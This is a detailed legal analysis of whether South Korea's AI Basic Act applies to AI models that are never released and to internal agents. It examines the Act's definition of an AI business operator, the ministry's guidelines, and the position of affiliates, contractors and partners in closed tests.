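# Whether South Korea's AI Basic Act reaches AI models that are developed but never released

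## The AI Basic Act and the question of models that are never released

South Korea's AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and places a short set of duties on companies that supply AI products and services. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT, or "the ministry") writes most of the detailed rules under the Act and enforces them.

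English-language sources use different names for the AI Basic Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, titled its 2025 translation *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The translation follows a Korean translation manual in rendering *gibonbeop* as "framework act" and notes that "basic act" would be more literal.

The Act's support provisions take up far more of its text than the duties it places on companies. In the official English contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the chapter on developing the technology and fostering the industry has 17 articles, on matters such as training data, start-ups, data centers and research institutes. The duties take up six, Articles 31 to 36. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, attributes this mix of support and regulation to political bargaining.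 In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) writes that ministry officials mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the industry, and that they implied they could not have won over civic groups and progressive lawmakers without some regulation. Park has been involved in the policymaking himself, advising the ministry in 2021 against copying the European Union's AI law and serving on the presidential council that has since called for amendments to the Act.

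### From bill to law

The government first put an AI law on its agenda in a national strategy of December 2019. Park recounts that lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the National Assembly's 2020–2024 term, and that a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, particularly to a clause setting out the principle "allow first, regulate later", and the bill lapsed at the end of the term.

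Nineteen bills followed in the next term. The Assembly's science and ICT committee merged them on 26 November 2024, without the disputed clause. On 17 December the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee urged members to approve the bill and fix any unfinished parts by amendment. The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favor, one against, and three abstained, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, one year before it was to take effect. Some English sources, including CSET, mistakenly give the month of promulgation, January 2025, as the month of passage.

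In Park's account, speed was the ministry's overriding goal, and the resulting Act contains plain drafting errors, such as two overlapping clauses on labeling AI-generated content. Where the Act does not deal with a model that has no users, lawmakers may therefore not have thought of the case, and it would be rash to assume they chose that outcome.

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. According to *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, the Assembly passed the amendment on 30 December 2025 and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311. Part of the amendment applied from 22 January, together with the original Act. The rest needed new detailed rules first and applied from 21 July 2026.

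### Four layers of rules

*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds "scant detail" in the statute on the scope of the duties and on which companies each duty covers. Three further layers of rules fill in the details, but not all have the same legal force.

| Layer | Who issues it | What it contains | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Definitions and the duties themselves | Binds companies and courts |
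| Enforcement decree | President | Matters that the Act delegates, e.g. the training-compute threshold for the safety duty | Binds companies and courts, within the delegation |
| Notice (*gosi*) | The ministry | Technical methods, e.g. how to carry out the safety measures and report on them | Depends on the clause that authorizes it |
| Guideline | The ministry, with its agencies | The ministry's reading of the Act, with examples | Does not bind courts |

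Ministerial notices are the hardest of the Act's instruments to classify as binding or non-binding. Korean courts generally treat a notice as binding when an Act delegates the subject to the minister and the notice stays within the limits of that delegation. Article 32(3), on safety, appears to make such a delegation, since under it the minister "shall determine and publicly notify" the methods for carrying out the duty. Article 34(2), on high-impact AI, has similar wording, but the minister may only "recommend" that companies comply. A company that ignores the safety notice is therefore probably breaking a binding rule, while one that departs from the notice on high-impact AI has more room to argue that it met the statutory duty in another way.

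The five guidelines date from January 2026 and cover identifying high-impact AI, the duties of companies that provide it, impact assessment, transparency and safety. The ministry had its agencies draft them, and assigned the safety guideline to the AI Safety Institute, which the Act provides for. None of them binds a judge interpreting the Act, as Park points out in disputing the ministry's reading of one of the central definitions. They still matter in practice because the ministry decides whom to investigate. A company can use a guideline to predict what the ministry will do, but much less reliably what a court will do. An exemption for internal use would therefore be worth more in the decree than in a guideline.

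The decree took a little over four months to get from draft to final text. The ministry reported a draft to the presidential AI strategy committee on 8 September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the same date. Park writes that the ministry released the draft decree on 17 September, together with draft notices and guidelines. Most likely the committee saw the draft first and the public got the full package nine days later. The formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

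The President signed the final text on 21 January 2026 as Presidential Decree No. 36053. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) records that the decree applied from the following day, except for provisions on digital medical devices, which took effect on 24 January. Companies therefore had one day between the final text and the start of their duties, but the government provided a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026).

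### What changed in July 2026

The government approved a revised decree on 14 July 2026, a week before the remaining amendments to the Act took effect. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists its subjects: AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying, groups who find AI hard to use and qualify for support, venture funding for start-ups, and the founding of AI research institutes. All four fall under the Act's provisions for promoting AI.

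The changes left a developer whose model stays in the laboratory in the same legal position on 22 July as on 20 July, though two of them concern related matters. The new Article 22-2 lets universities and companies set up institutes for AI development with the minister's permission, and these institutes could well build models that nobody outside ever uses. But the decree's provisions on them, as Shin & Kim described the May draft, cover the staff, facilities and finances that a founder needs and the support that the state can offer. They do not include safety rules for the models. The other change, the definition of "AI-vulnerable" groups, has some effect on the regulatory part of the Act, since Article 35 requires a company that assesses the impact of high-impact AI to consider the characteristics of these groups. That assessment, however, concerns products and services that a company provides.

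The same seems true of a further amendment, on sharing training data from government projects. *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reported that it passed in October 2026. More substantial changes may follow, because the government decided in November to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

### The duties in brief

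The Act's duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning, roughly, those who develop AI and provide it and those who provide products or services that use it. There are four groups of duties:

- Transparency (Article 31): an operator must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must mark the output of generative AI as such.
- Safety (Article 32): an operator must identify, assess and reduce the risks of any AI system whose training used more computation than the decree's threshold, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and submit the results to the ministry.
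- High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35): an operator that provides AI for listed areas such as energy, medical devices or hiring, where it may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, must check whether its system falls in this category, adopt measures such as risk management and human oversight, and make an effort to assess the effect on people's rights.
- Local representative (Article 36): a foreign operator above certain levels of revenue or Korean users must appoint a representative in the country.

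If an operator does not comply, the ministry can order it to correct or suspend what it is doing, and in some cases can fine it up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars).

### Unreleased models and internal agents

Most discussion of these duties assumes a product with users. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, advises firms to assess compliance before launch and to include AI governance in their plans for entering the Korean market. This is sensible advice for companies with a product to launch, but AI developers also have models they have not launched, including some they never will.

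An unreleased model here means a trained model that its developer has not made available to anyone outside the company. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It said it did not plan to release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months. In the meantime, the company's researchers could use the model but its customers could not. Other models are never released because they were experiments, cost too much to run, or served only to help build a successor.

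An internal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks only within the company that runs it. It might write and test code in the company's repositories, or plan and run experiments for its research staff. The company may build the agent on an unreleased model, a model it already sells to the public, or a model licensed from someone else, and the legal analysis may differ in each case.

Neither term comes from the Act, but lack of release alone does not put a model outside the Act's subject matter. In CSET's translation, the Act defines "artificial intelligence" as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning and reasoning, and an "AI system" as an AI-based system that infers results, such as predictions and decisions, that affect real or virtual environments. Neither definition depends on a sale, a launch or a user. A coding agent that changes files on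 a company's servers would seem to meet both as soon as the company starts using it. Any exemption for such an agent has to come from elsewhere in the Act, such as the definition of the operator or the wording of the individual duties.

A model can pose risks even if it is only used internally. An agent with access to code, accounts or servers can leak data or damage systems, including other people's systems if it is connected to them. Outsiders have little chance of spotting a fault before it does harm. Thieves may also steal the model and use it without the developer's safeguards. Korean lawmakers have begun to address some of these risks. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would require operators to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the security and malfunction risks of its links to external systems.

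The text of the Act supports both readings on whether any of its duties apply before a developer provides a model to someone. The definition of the regulated party links developing AI to providing it, which suggests that a company with only unreleased models has no duties under the Act. Yet the safety duty in Article 32 covers risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", and a model's lifecycle, as ordinarily understood, starts well before its release. The Act's application is even less clear for a company that sells one AI product and keeps a stronger model unreleased. The product may make the company an AI business operator, but it is uncertain whether its duties would then cover only that product or also the unreleased model.

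## Who the Act regulates: those who develop AI and provide it

A developer that is not an "AI business operator" owes nothing under Articles 31 to 36. Article 2(7) sets three conditions for being one. The party must be a corporation, an organization, an individual or a public body. It must engage in business related to the AI industry. It must also fit at least one of two descriptions, given here after the unofficial translation by Kang, who published a guide to the Act for businesses in February 2025:

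- (a) AI development business operator: one who develops AI and provides it.
- (b) AI-using business operator: one who provides AI products or AI services using AI that a development business operator has provided.

### The entity and its link to the AI industry

The Act places almost no limit on what kind of entity can be an operator. In CSET's translation, the public bodies it covers include national and local governments and public institutions. A city government or a single programmer who releases a model can therefore be an operator, just as a listed company can.

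The required link to the AI industry narrows the definition a little. In Kang's translation, the AI industry is one that "develops, manufactures, produces, or distributes" products using AI or AI technology, or that provides services related to those products. An operator's business need only be "related to" this industry, so a company whose main activity is training models could hardly deny the connection. A shipbuilder that trains a model to plan its own welding, and sells only ships, has a better argument that its business is unrelated, but "related to" is broad enough that the argument might fail. Being a non-profit probably does not help a developer, because the Korean word for business in this clause, *saeop*, also covers public projects, and a definition that includes government bodies can hardly depend on a profit motive.

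DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* first describes operators as individuals or entities "engaged in AI-related activities", which on its own would cover a laboratory that has never released anything. It then sets out two categories of operator, as the Act does, and most of the limits on the term come from those categories.

### How the Korean text joins "develop" and "provide"

The Korean wording of item (a) is 인공지능을 개발하여 제공하는 자 (*ingongjineungeul gaebalhayeo jegonghaneun ja*), which literally means "a person who, having developed AI, provides it".

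| Korean | Literal sense | Role in the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 인공지능을 | AI | Object, stated once for both verbs |
| 개발하여 | developing, having developed | First verb, with an ending that links it to the next |
| 제공하는 | who provides | Main verb, describing the noun that follows |
| 자 | person | Covers companies as well as individuals |

In item (a), the first verb, "develop", has the ending *-yeo*. This ending links an action to a later one by the same subject, and usually means that the first action comes before the second or makes it possible. A verb with this ending cannot complete the description by itself, so someone who has only developed AI has done just the first of the two actions in item (a).

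The Assembly could have made the two verbs alternatives by using the equally ordinary Korean ending *-geona*. The phrase would then be 개발하거나 제공하는 자, "a person who develops or provides", and would cover a laboratory with no customers. The definition immediately before this one does use alternatives, so a company that develops AI products belongs to the AI industry even if it doesn't distribute them. A laboratory can therefore be part of the AI industry without being an AI business operator.

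When Korean links two verbs in this way and states the object only once, the natural reading is that the person provides the same AI they developed. Suppose a company resells another firm's model and trains its own model for research. It develops AI and provides AI, but it does not provide the AI it developed. Its resale business makes it an AI-using business operator under item (b), and it would be a stretch to call it a development business operator as well.

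Article 2 does not define "develop" or "provide". It also does not specify when a company becomes an operator, e.g. whether one that has announced a launch for next spring already qualifies. The wording suggests that it does not, since *jegonghaneun* describes someone who provides, not someone who plans to. By contrast, Article 31(1), in the translation that Park reproduces, applies to an operator that "intends to provide" certain products or services. The drafters could have used the same words in Article 2(7) if they had wanted operator status to begin before release.

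### Products built on a company's own model

Item (b) applies only if the AI inside the product comes from a development business operator. This makes it hard to classify the most familiar kind of AI company, one that trains a model and offers it to the public only through its own chatbot. If running a chatbot counted as providing an "AI service" but not as providing "AI", the company would fall outside item (a). It would also fall outside item (b), because its model would not have come from a development business operator. The Act would then not cover the companies that lawmakers most obviously had in mind.

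The sensible solution is to treat a service that runs on a model as one way of providing that model, and the ministry appears to do so. In Park's example of the ministry's interpretation, a company that develops and supplies an AI hiring tool is both a development business operator and an AI-using business operator, while a firm that only resells the tool is an AI-using business operator.

Kang calls the two categories "AI developer" and "AI deployer". The second label can mislead because under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it supplies anything to others. Park reports that Korean readers at first understood item (b) in a similar way, because it refers to using AI. The ministry then emphasized the item's other element, providing a product or service, and so excluded purely internal use. Park thinks this interpretation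 assigns duties to the wrong companies, but it points fairly clearly toward excluding unreleased models, since the ministry treated provision as decisive where the text left some choice.

### What the drafting history shows

Korean lawmakers had already seen a definition that did not require a business to provide AI. A bill on AI liability, published on 28 February 2023 and available in English in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), defined an AI business operator as a person who "develops or utilizes" AI. It defined a developer as anyone who "engages in economic activities related to the development of artificial intelligence", which would have included a commercial laboratory from the first day of a training run.

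The bill's duties suited that wider scope. A developer of high-risk AI would have had to assess risks to life and safety in connection with development, keep documents for each stage, and strengthen cybersecurity during the work. None of these tasks requires a customer, so a company could have broken the law with a model it later abandoned.

The liability bill shows that a development-only definition was available to Korean drafters, but it is not evidence that anyone considered that definition for the AI Basic Act and rejected it. The bill came from the previous Assembly and was not one of the nineteen bills behind the Act.

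The origins of the safety duty in Article 32 also suggest, though not conclusively, that the Act doesn't reach unreleased models. Park traces the duty partly to SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place before training began. The Korean drafters kept a training-compute threshold but applied it to the AI business operator, a term that already included provision. They may have meant to narrow the duty, or they may equally have chosen the term for convenience, since the merged bill used it for all its duties.

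The committee record might be expected to settle which it was. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act and social security by a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, goes through minutes of committee meetings between September and December 2024 and picks out five issues:

- the balance between promotion and regulation, including whether the title should refer to AI or to the AI industry,
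- unequal access to digital technology,
- the relative influence of EU and US rules,
- the term "AI ethics",
- the exclusion for national defense and security.

The meaning of "provides" is not on the list. 양 was reading with social security in mind and may have left out a passing remark about the definition. Still, the members clearly discussed the Act's scope, and they focused on the defense exclusion.

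Critics of the definition have mostly focused on a different problem, how to divide duties between a supplier and its business customers. Park notes that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked the Korean government for a clearer definition of AI business operators as early as 2021. CCIA (2025), a US technology industry group, told the ministry that the term was too broad and that the rules applied it inconsistently. It wanted the decree to separate the duties of developers who build and provide systems from those of companies that integrate the systems into services for end users. CCIA, too, was describing developers that provide their systems to others. Park criticizes the Act for putting every company in the supply chain into a single category and leaving the ministry to distinguish between them. Neither Park's analysis of the definition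 nor Kang's guide discusses a developer with no customers.

### A laboratory that provides nothing

A Korean laboratory that trains large models and publishes papers about them, but lets nobody outside use them, may well do business related to the AI industry. However, it is not a development business operator, because it does not provide AI, and it has no product or service that could bring it under item (b). It therefore has none of the duties that the Act places on operators, no matter how much computation it uses or how capable its models are.

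The Act's safety duty applies only to operators. The best argument that the Act reaches unreleased models is that this duty covers the whole AI lifecycle. That coverage can affect how far back an operator's risk management has to go, but it cannot easily make a company an operator. Once a developer releases a model, the ministry could reasonably expect it to have dealt with risks from the training stage. A developer that never releases one is not an operator, so this expectation would not apply to it.

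### A company that sells one model and keeps another

If a company sells a chatbot and keeps a stronger model for its own researchers, whether the Act covers that stronger model depends on what operator status applies to.

If operator status is decided separately for each model, a company is an operator only for the AI it provides, so the in-house model stays outside the Act until someone outside the company receives it. If the status attaches to the company, a company that provides any AI is an operator in general. Duties that expressly require provision would still not apply to the in-house model, but other duties could.

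| Company | Per-model reading | Per-company reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trains models and releases none | Not an operator | Not an operator |
| Sells a chatbot, keeps a stronger model | Operator for the chatbot only | Operator; some duties may reach the stronger model |
| Sells a spam filter it built, trains a very large research model | Operator for the filter only | Operator; some duties may reach the research model |
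| Resells another firm's model, trains its own for research | AI-using operator for the resold product only | AI-using operator in general |

In the last case, the way the ministry allocates duties would limit the effect of the per-company reading. The statute imposes the safety duty on all AI business operators, but according to Park's comparison of the rules, the ministry assigns it to development business operators. The duty would then not apply to a reseller, even if its status as an AI business operator covered everything it did.

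#### The wording

The per-company reading is grammatically simpler, because Article 2(7) describes a type of person and does not add "with respect to the AI so provided". A company that brews and sells beer is still a brewery if it keeps one cask unsold. Rules on labeling bottles would not apply to that cask, but rules on the safety of the brewery's equipment might.

The articles on high-impact AI give this reading some further support. Articles 33, 34 and 35 each apply to an operator "when providing" AI or a product or service that uses it. Those words would be largely unnecessary if a company were an operator only for what it provides. Article 32 does not contain them, which a court could take as a sign that the safety duty extends beyond the AI an operator provides. The argument has some merit but is not strong, because the Act was drafted hurriedly and "when providing" also sets the deadline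 for an operator to review its system.

The per-model reading relies on the connection between the two verbs. If the AI a company provides must be the AI it developed, then the definition is about a particular piece of AI, and it is natural to apply it to each model separately. The Act's other roles work this way too. In Park's hiring example, the company that uses the tool to recruit staff is a "user", whom the supplier has to inform and protect. If this company also sells a scheduling assistant it built itself, it is an operator for the assistant and a user of the hiring tool, so its role depends on the product. However, nothing in the Act prevents a company from being both at once, so the example does not rule out a general operator status.

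In a February 2026 client note, the law firm Shin & Kim summarizes the Act as applying when an operator provides high-impact, generative or high-performance AI. For high-performance AI, which the safety duty covers, the word "provides" does not come from Article 32. The firm evidently treats provision as a condition of the whole scheme, which leads to the same result as the per-model reading. This is weak evidence, though, because the summary is one line long and the note does not argue the point.

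#### The purpose of the Act

An argument that the Act aims to regulate the making of AI models cannot rest on Article 1. CSET's English translation refers to regulations for the "sound development" of AI, which sounds as though it covers making models. But the Korean word in Article 1, as reproduced in Shin & Kim's 2024 summary of the bill (Shin & Kim), is *baljeon*, which means progress or advancement. Item (a) of the operator definition uses a different word, *gaebal*, which means developing a product or a technology.

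The article also aims to protect people's rights and dignity, which favors covering in-house models that could harm outsiders, and to strengthen national competitiveness, which favors leaving research alone. The Act's duties mostly protect users. Park considers this a design mistake and compares AI with environmental hazards, against which the law protects everyone they may affect: "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect." If Korean law followed Park's principle, the lack of users would be a poor reason not to cover an unreleased model. But the Act's only rule for other affected people is the impact assessment, so its duties could protect few people when a model has no users.

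The per-company reading would also produce odd distinctions. The Act defines AI broadly enough to include a simple spam filter, so if two companies had identical research models and only one sold such a filter, only that company would have to manage its research model's risks. The per-model reading also has an awkward result, since a company could keep its most capable system outside the Act for years while its weaker products were covered. But that result at least depends on a fact about the model, which is that nobody outside the company has received it.

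#### The rule on laws that impose burdens

Korean courts strictly interpret rules that authorize burdensome administrative measures. In judgment 2007Du13791 of 28 February 2008, the Supreme Court held that an authority may not extend such a rule too far, or apply it by analogy, to the disadvantage of the person concerned. A court may still consider the purpose of the law, but its interpretation must stay within the ordinary meaning of the words. Under Article 6 of the Act on the Regulation of Violations of Public Order, conduct can lead to an administrative fine only if a law makes it a violation. Both rules are relevant to the AI Basic Act because the ministry enforces it through correction orders and administrative fines.

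Strict interpretation confirms the grammatical reading, under which a laboratory that develops AI but does not provide it is not an operator. To treat the laboratory as one, the ministry would have to read "develops and provides" as "develops or provides". The ordinary meaning of the words does not allow that, even for the sake of safety.

The rule helps the company with the chatbot less. In ordinary language, a company that develops and provides a chatbot develops and provides AI, so the per-company reading does not go beyond the Act's words. The rule prohibits excessive extension but does not require a court to choose the narrowest available meaning. It would still help the company if the ministry issued a correction order about a model that no outsider had ever used, particularly because the ministry itself has stressed provision in its reading of item (b).

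The per-model reading is therefore more likely to prevail, though this is much less certain than the conclusion about the pure laboratory. The ministry could make the question less pressing by stating in its guidelines that operator status applies model by model, but a court could still disagree. A ruling may also be some way off, because the grace period for investigations and fines lasts until at least January 2027.

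## What counts as providing: internal agents, affiliates and outside testers

Operator status begins only when a company provides AI to someone, whether that status attaches to the company or to each of its models. Article 2 does not define "provide", so the ministry's guidance is the main aid in deciding whether giving AI to the company's own staff, a sister company or an outside tester counts. Most of that guidance concerns AI-using business operators, the second category in the definition.

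### Internal use in the ministry's guidelines

The ministry and one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), published the High-Impact AI Determination Guideline on 22 January 2026. In Park's rendering, page 14 treats two groups as AI-using business operators: those who deliver products that perform an AI-based function for users, and those who offer users a service that relies on AI. It leaves out two others:

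- those who use AI internally to develop products or services that their own business needs,
- those who provide only the results of using AI.

A coding agent that works on a company's software and a research agent that runs experiments for the company's next product both fit the first exclusion easily. An agent that keeps the accounts or ranks staff for promotion fits less well, because it develops nothing. Its owner would have to rely on the main rule, that an operator supplies a product or service to users.

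Andrew Eichen's IAPP article on the Act describes the exclusion more narrowly, as internal use for "experimentation, testing or reference purposes". An agent that writes production code every day does more than that. The two accounts may translate the same Korean differently or draw on different guidelines, so a company that relies on the exclusion should check the Korean wording against what its agent does.

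Siseop Shim, a ministry official, stated the main rule more broadly at a press briefing on 20 January 2026, saying that only those who provide AI services or products are operators (The Asia Business Daily, *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*). That rule covers both categories of operator, whereas the exclusion on page 14 concerns only AI-using operators, so it helps a company whose agents run on a model it built itself.

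One answer in the ministry's guideline on operator duties seems to conflict with this. According to the answer, a company that buys a high-impact system from a developer and merely operates it needs a risk management plan, because AI-using business operators need one too. Yet under the determination guideline, a company that buys a hiring tool for its own recruitment is a user and has no such duty. The ministry may have meant a company that runs the system for customers, which would remove the conflict, but the answer does not include that condition.

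### Park's objection and the ministry's reason

Park argues that item (b) of the definition fits deployers better than the developers and resellers the ministry applies it to. A hospital or a hiring company uses AI in the ordinary sense, but a firm that resells a tool does not. Park adds that lawmakers modeled the Act on the EU's, which regulates deployers, and that the ministry's guidelines would not prevent a court from adopting this reading.

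According to Park, the ministry was concerned about the burden on the whole economy. If using AI at work were enough to make a company an AI business operator, banks, hospitals and manufacturers would all qualify. The ministry chose to reduce the Act's reach through guidance and to shift deployers' duties to their suppliers, rather than ask the National Assembly to narrow the Act.

Park has the better argument on the word "use", and the ministry on the word "provide". Some companies clearly do both. Shin & Kim gives the example of Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models. Item (b) clearly describes this kind of business, so a court would not have to extend it to resellers or hospitals to give it a purpose. To cover a hiring company, the court would have to find that the company provides an "AI service", and it is hard to say that a job applicant rejected by a tool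 has received one.

### Internal agents if a court sided with Park

A ruling for Park would make little difference to most internal agents, because item (b) would still cover the company only if it provides an AI product or service. The effect would depend partly on whose model the agent runs on.

| Model behind the agent | Under the ministry's reading | Under Park's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own unreleased model | Not an operator for the agent | Still outside item (b), as no development business operator has provided the model |
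| A model the company also sells | Operator for the model it sells, but not for the agent | The same, unless the agent's work amounts to a service for outsiders |
| A model licensed from another firm | User of the supplier's AI | Operator only if the agent's work amounts to a service for outsiders |

The Act is most likely to affect agents that deal with people outside the company, e.g. by answering customers or assessing their applications. An agent that tests code or plans training runs has no such contact. Courts also interpret burdensome provisions strictly, which would make it difficult to describe that agent's work as a service to anyone.

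The ministry is unlikely to bring the issue to court, since it would have to act against its own guideline. A civil claim is more likely, for example from a rejected loan applicant who argues that the bank broke the Act. Companies that had followed the guideline would still have some protection from fines. Under Article 8 of the Act on the Regulation of Violations of Public Order, an authority cannot fine someone who mistakenly believed, with good reason, that their conduct was lawful.

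### The bank that builds its own AI

ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reports an argument that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, made at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. Suppose a financial company builds an AI system and uses it internally to screen loan applications. Because customers receive loans rather than the AI itself, the company could conclude that it is neither a development business operator nor an AI-using one, and so need not tell applicants about the AI. But applicants who do not know about the AI can hardly contest its assessment.

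Kang Ji-won proposed clarifying who counts as an operator so that companies could not conclude that the Act exempts internal AI. Kang did not say that the Act does so, and called the conclusion out of line with reality.

Park's reading would close only half of this gap. A bank that bought its screening tool from a developer could become an AI-using operator, but a bank that built the same tool would still fall outside item (b). The second bank would be an operator only if a court held that it provides its AI to applicants through the loan service. Eichen comes close to this view in arguing that the duty to give notice appears to apply when an operator uses a high-impact system to provide a service, even if customers never interact with the AI. But this reading still assumes that the company using the system is already an operator.

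The ministry's examples do not resolve the matter. At the January briefing, officials used a bank's loan screening to illustrate high-impact AI, The Asia Business Daily reported. They said the system would fall outside the category if an employee reviewed its output and made the final decision. If the bank had no duties in any case, it would not need to know whether the system was high-impact, but a company selling the tool to banks still would.

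The published figures on companies' questions about the Act do not show how many concern internal use. According to ETnews's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026), the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact status. The other 132 may include questions about whether a company is an operator at all. In the same article, 선지원, a law professor at Hanyang University, called for binding rules on what makes AI high-impact, so that companies could predict the outcome. The case for binding rules is at least as strong for internal use, where companies depend on a guideline.

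### Employees

The Act defines a user as one who receives an AI product or service. Read literally, this definition could include an engineer whose employer supplies a coding agent. The employer would then be providing AI whenever it gave staff a new AI tool, and an unreleased model would count as provided once its developers started using it.

The ministry's guidance supports the opposite view, that staff are not users. Companies act through their staff, so an exclusion for internal use would exclude almost nothing if staff were users. In the ministry's hiring example, the user is the company that bought the tool, and the recruiters who operate it have no separate role. The EU's AI Act expressly requires certain deployers to inform workers about high-risk AI in the workplace. The Korean Act has no such rule, which is some evidence that its drafters did not have employees in mind as recipients.

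The answer is less certain when employees do not use the AI for the company's work. An employer that offers staff a chatbot for private use, as a benefit, looks more like a provider. Employees evaluated by an agent receive no service from it but may suffer from its mistakes, so they are closer to what the Act calls "affected persons" than to users. No authority has yet decided whether an employee can be a user of the employer's AI.

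### Parent and sister companies

Giving an affiliate access is more likely to count as providing. The definition of an operator applies to each corporation, and a parent and its subsidiary are separate corporations under Korean law. Korean competition law has a concept of a "business group" for companies under common control, but Article 2 of the AI Basic Act has no such concept. Article 2 also does not require payment or an offer to the public. If a conglomerate's research subsidiary trains a model and lets a sister company use it, the subsidiary has, in ordinary language, developed AI and provided it.

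This conclusion is strongest where the sister company builds the model into something it sells. The sister company would then be an AI-using operator, a status that under item (b) requires a development business operator to have provided the AI. If access within a group did not count as providing, a conglomerate could keep both companies outside the Act by training a model in one and selling the product from the other.

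The research subsidiary has a better defense if the sister company uses the model only for its own work. It can argue that the group is one business and that the ministry's exclusion covers what a business needs for itself. But the ministry treats a hiring company as the user of a tool it buys, so the supplier keeps its role even when the recipient uses the tool only internally. The subsidiary would have to show that common ownership justifies different treatment.

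CCIA asked the ministry to define users as the final recipients of an AI product or service, excluding companies that integrate AI into their own services. This definition would change whom a developer has to inform and protect, but it would not settle whether the developer is an operator. Under item (a), a developer must provide AI to count as an operator, and the item does not mention users.

A developer that wants a model to be clearly outside the Act would therefore be safer keeping it within one corporation. Sharing it with that corporation's divisions and branches raises no problem, since a company cannot provide something to itself. Neither the Act nor the ministry's known guidance contains a rule for affiliates, and a court could still treat a closely integrated group as a single business.

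### Contractors

Eichen reports that, under the ministry's guidance, a company that hires a contractor to build a model is the developer if the company has sufficient control over the design process. If the company then keeps the finished model to itself, it has developed AI without providing it, just as if its own staff had built the model.

The contractor has a weaker case than its client for falling outside the Act. It has built a model and handed it to the client, which on the Act's plain wording is developing AI and providing it. The contractor could reply that the client was the real developer and that the handover was one step in the client's project. But in Eichen's account the client may "also" be the developer, which leaves room for both to be developers. So a contractor could become an operator through a model that the public never sees, while its client does not.

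In the second case, outside engineers, data annotators or safety testers use the company's unreleased model to do work for that company. They resemble employees more than customers, especially if they work on the company's systems and are not allowed to use the model for anyone else. If a consultancy is also allowed to use the model for its other clients, the company has probably provided it, because the consultancy has received something of value to its own business. The Act does not contain this distinction, but it follows from the ministry's emphasis on a company's own needs.

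### Closed tests with partners

The Act sets no minimum number of recipients. A developer that gives ten partner companies access to a model before launch has provided it in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the partners pay nothing and sign confidentiality agreements. The ministry could reasonably treat those companies as users from the first day of the test.

The exclusion for internal testing is of limited help to the developer. A partner that only tries out the model is using it internally, so the partner does not become an AI-using operator. But the developer has given another company access to its AI, and that must be assessed separately.

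The EU's AI Act has a general exclusion for research, testing and development before an AI system reaches the market, but the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Korean Act has no equivalent, and its only express exclusion concerns national defense and security. Korean developers therefore have to argue that a test does not yet count as providing AI, whereas in the EU they could often rely on a written exclusion.

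That argument depends on how the test works:

- If the developer runs the partner's questions itself and sends back the answers, the partner receives only results.
- If the partner can query the model directly, it probably receives an AI service.
- If the partner connects the model to a product that its own customers use, the model has reached the public, whatever the parties call the arrangement.

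Officials drew a distinction at the January briefing that might help classify a very short trial. According to The Asia Business Daily, someone who develops an image generator purely as a hobby or for a one-off purpose is not an operator, but someone who continually uses and updates it for promotion or business is. The example concerned an individual. A technology company that tests a commercial model with future customers is much closer to the second description, even if the test lasts only a week.

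### Government evaluations

Teams competing in the ministry's program to develop Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on) submit their models for evaluation. A team that hands over an unreleased model, or gives evaluators access to it, has let outsiders use it. The Act does not exempt transfers to the state.

Submitting a model to outside evaluators probably does not by itself count as providing it, because they measure the model and do not use it for their own business. Article 30(3), as the Business Software Alliance quotes it in its 2025 comments to the ministry, supports this view. It requires an operator that intends to provide high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand. Nobody could do so if giving the model to a verifier already counted as providing it. The article concerns high-impact AI, but verifying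 a model before providing it makes sense for other models too.

The alliance asked the ministry to accept independent testing teams within the developer, mainly because outside auditors would see confidential information. Testing within the company would also avoid the question of whether giving testers access counts as providing the model. A team in a government program may not have that option.

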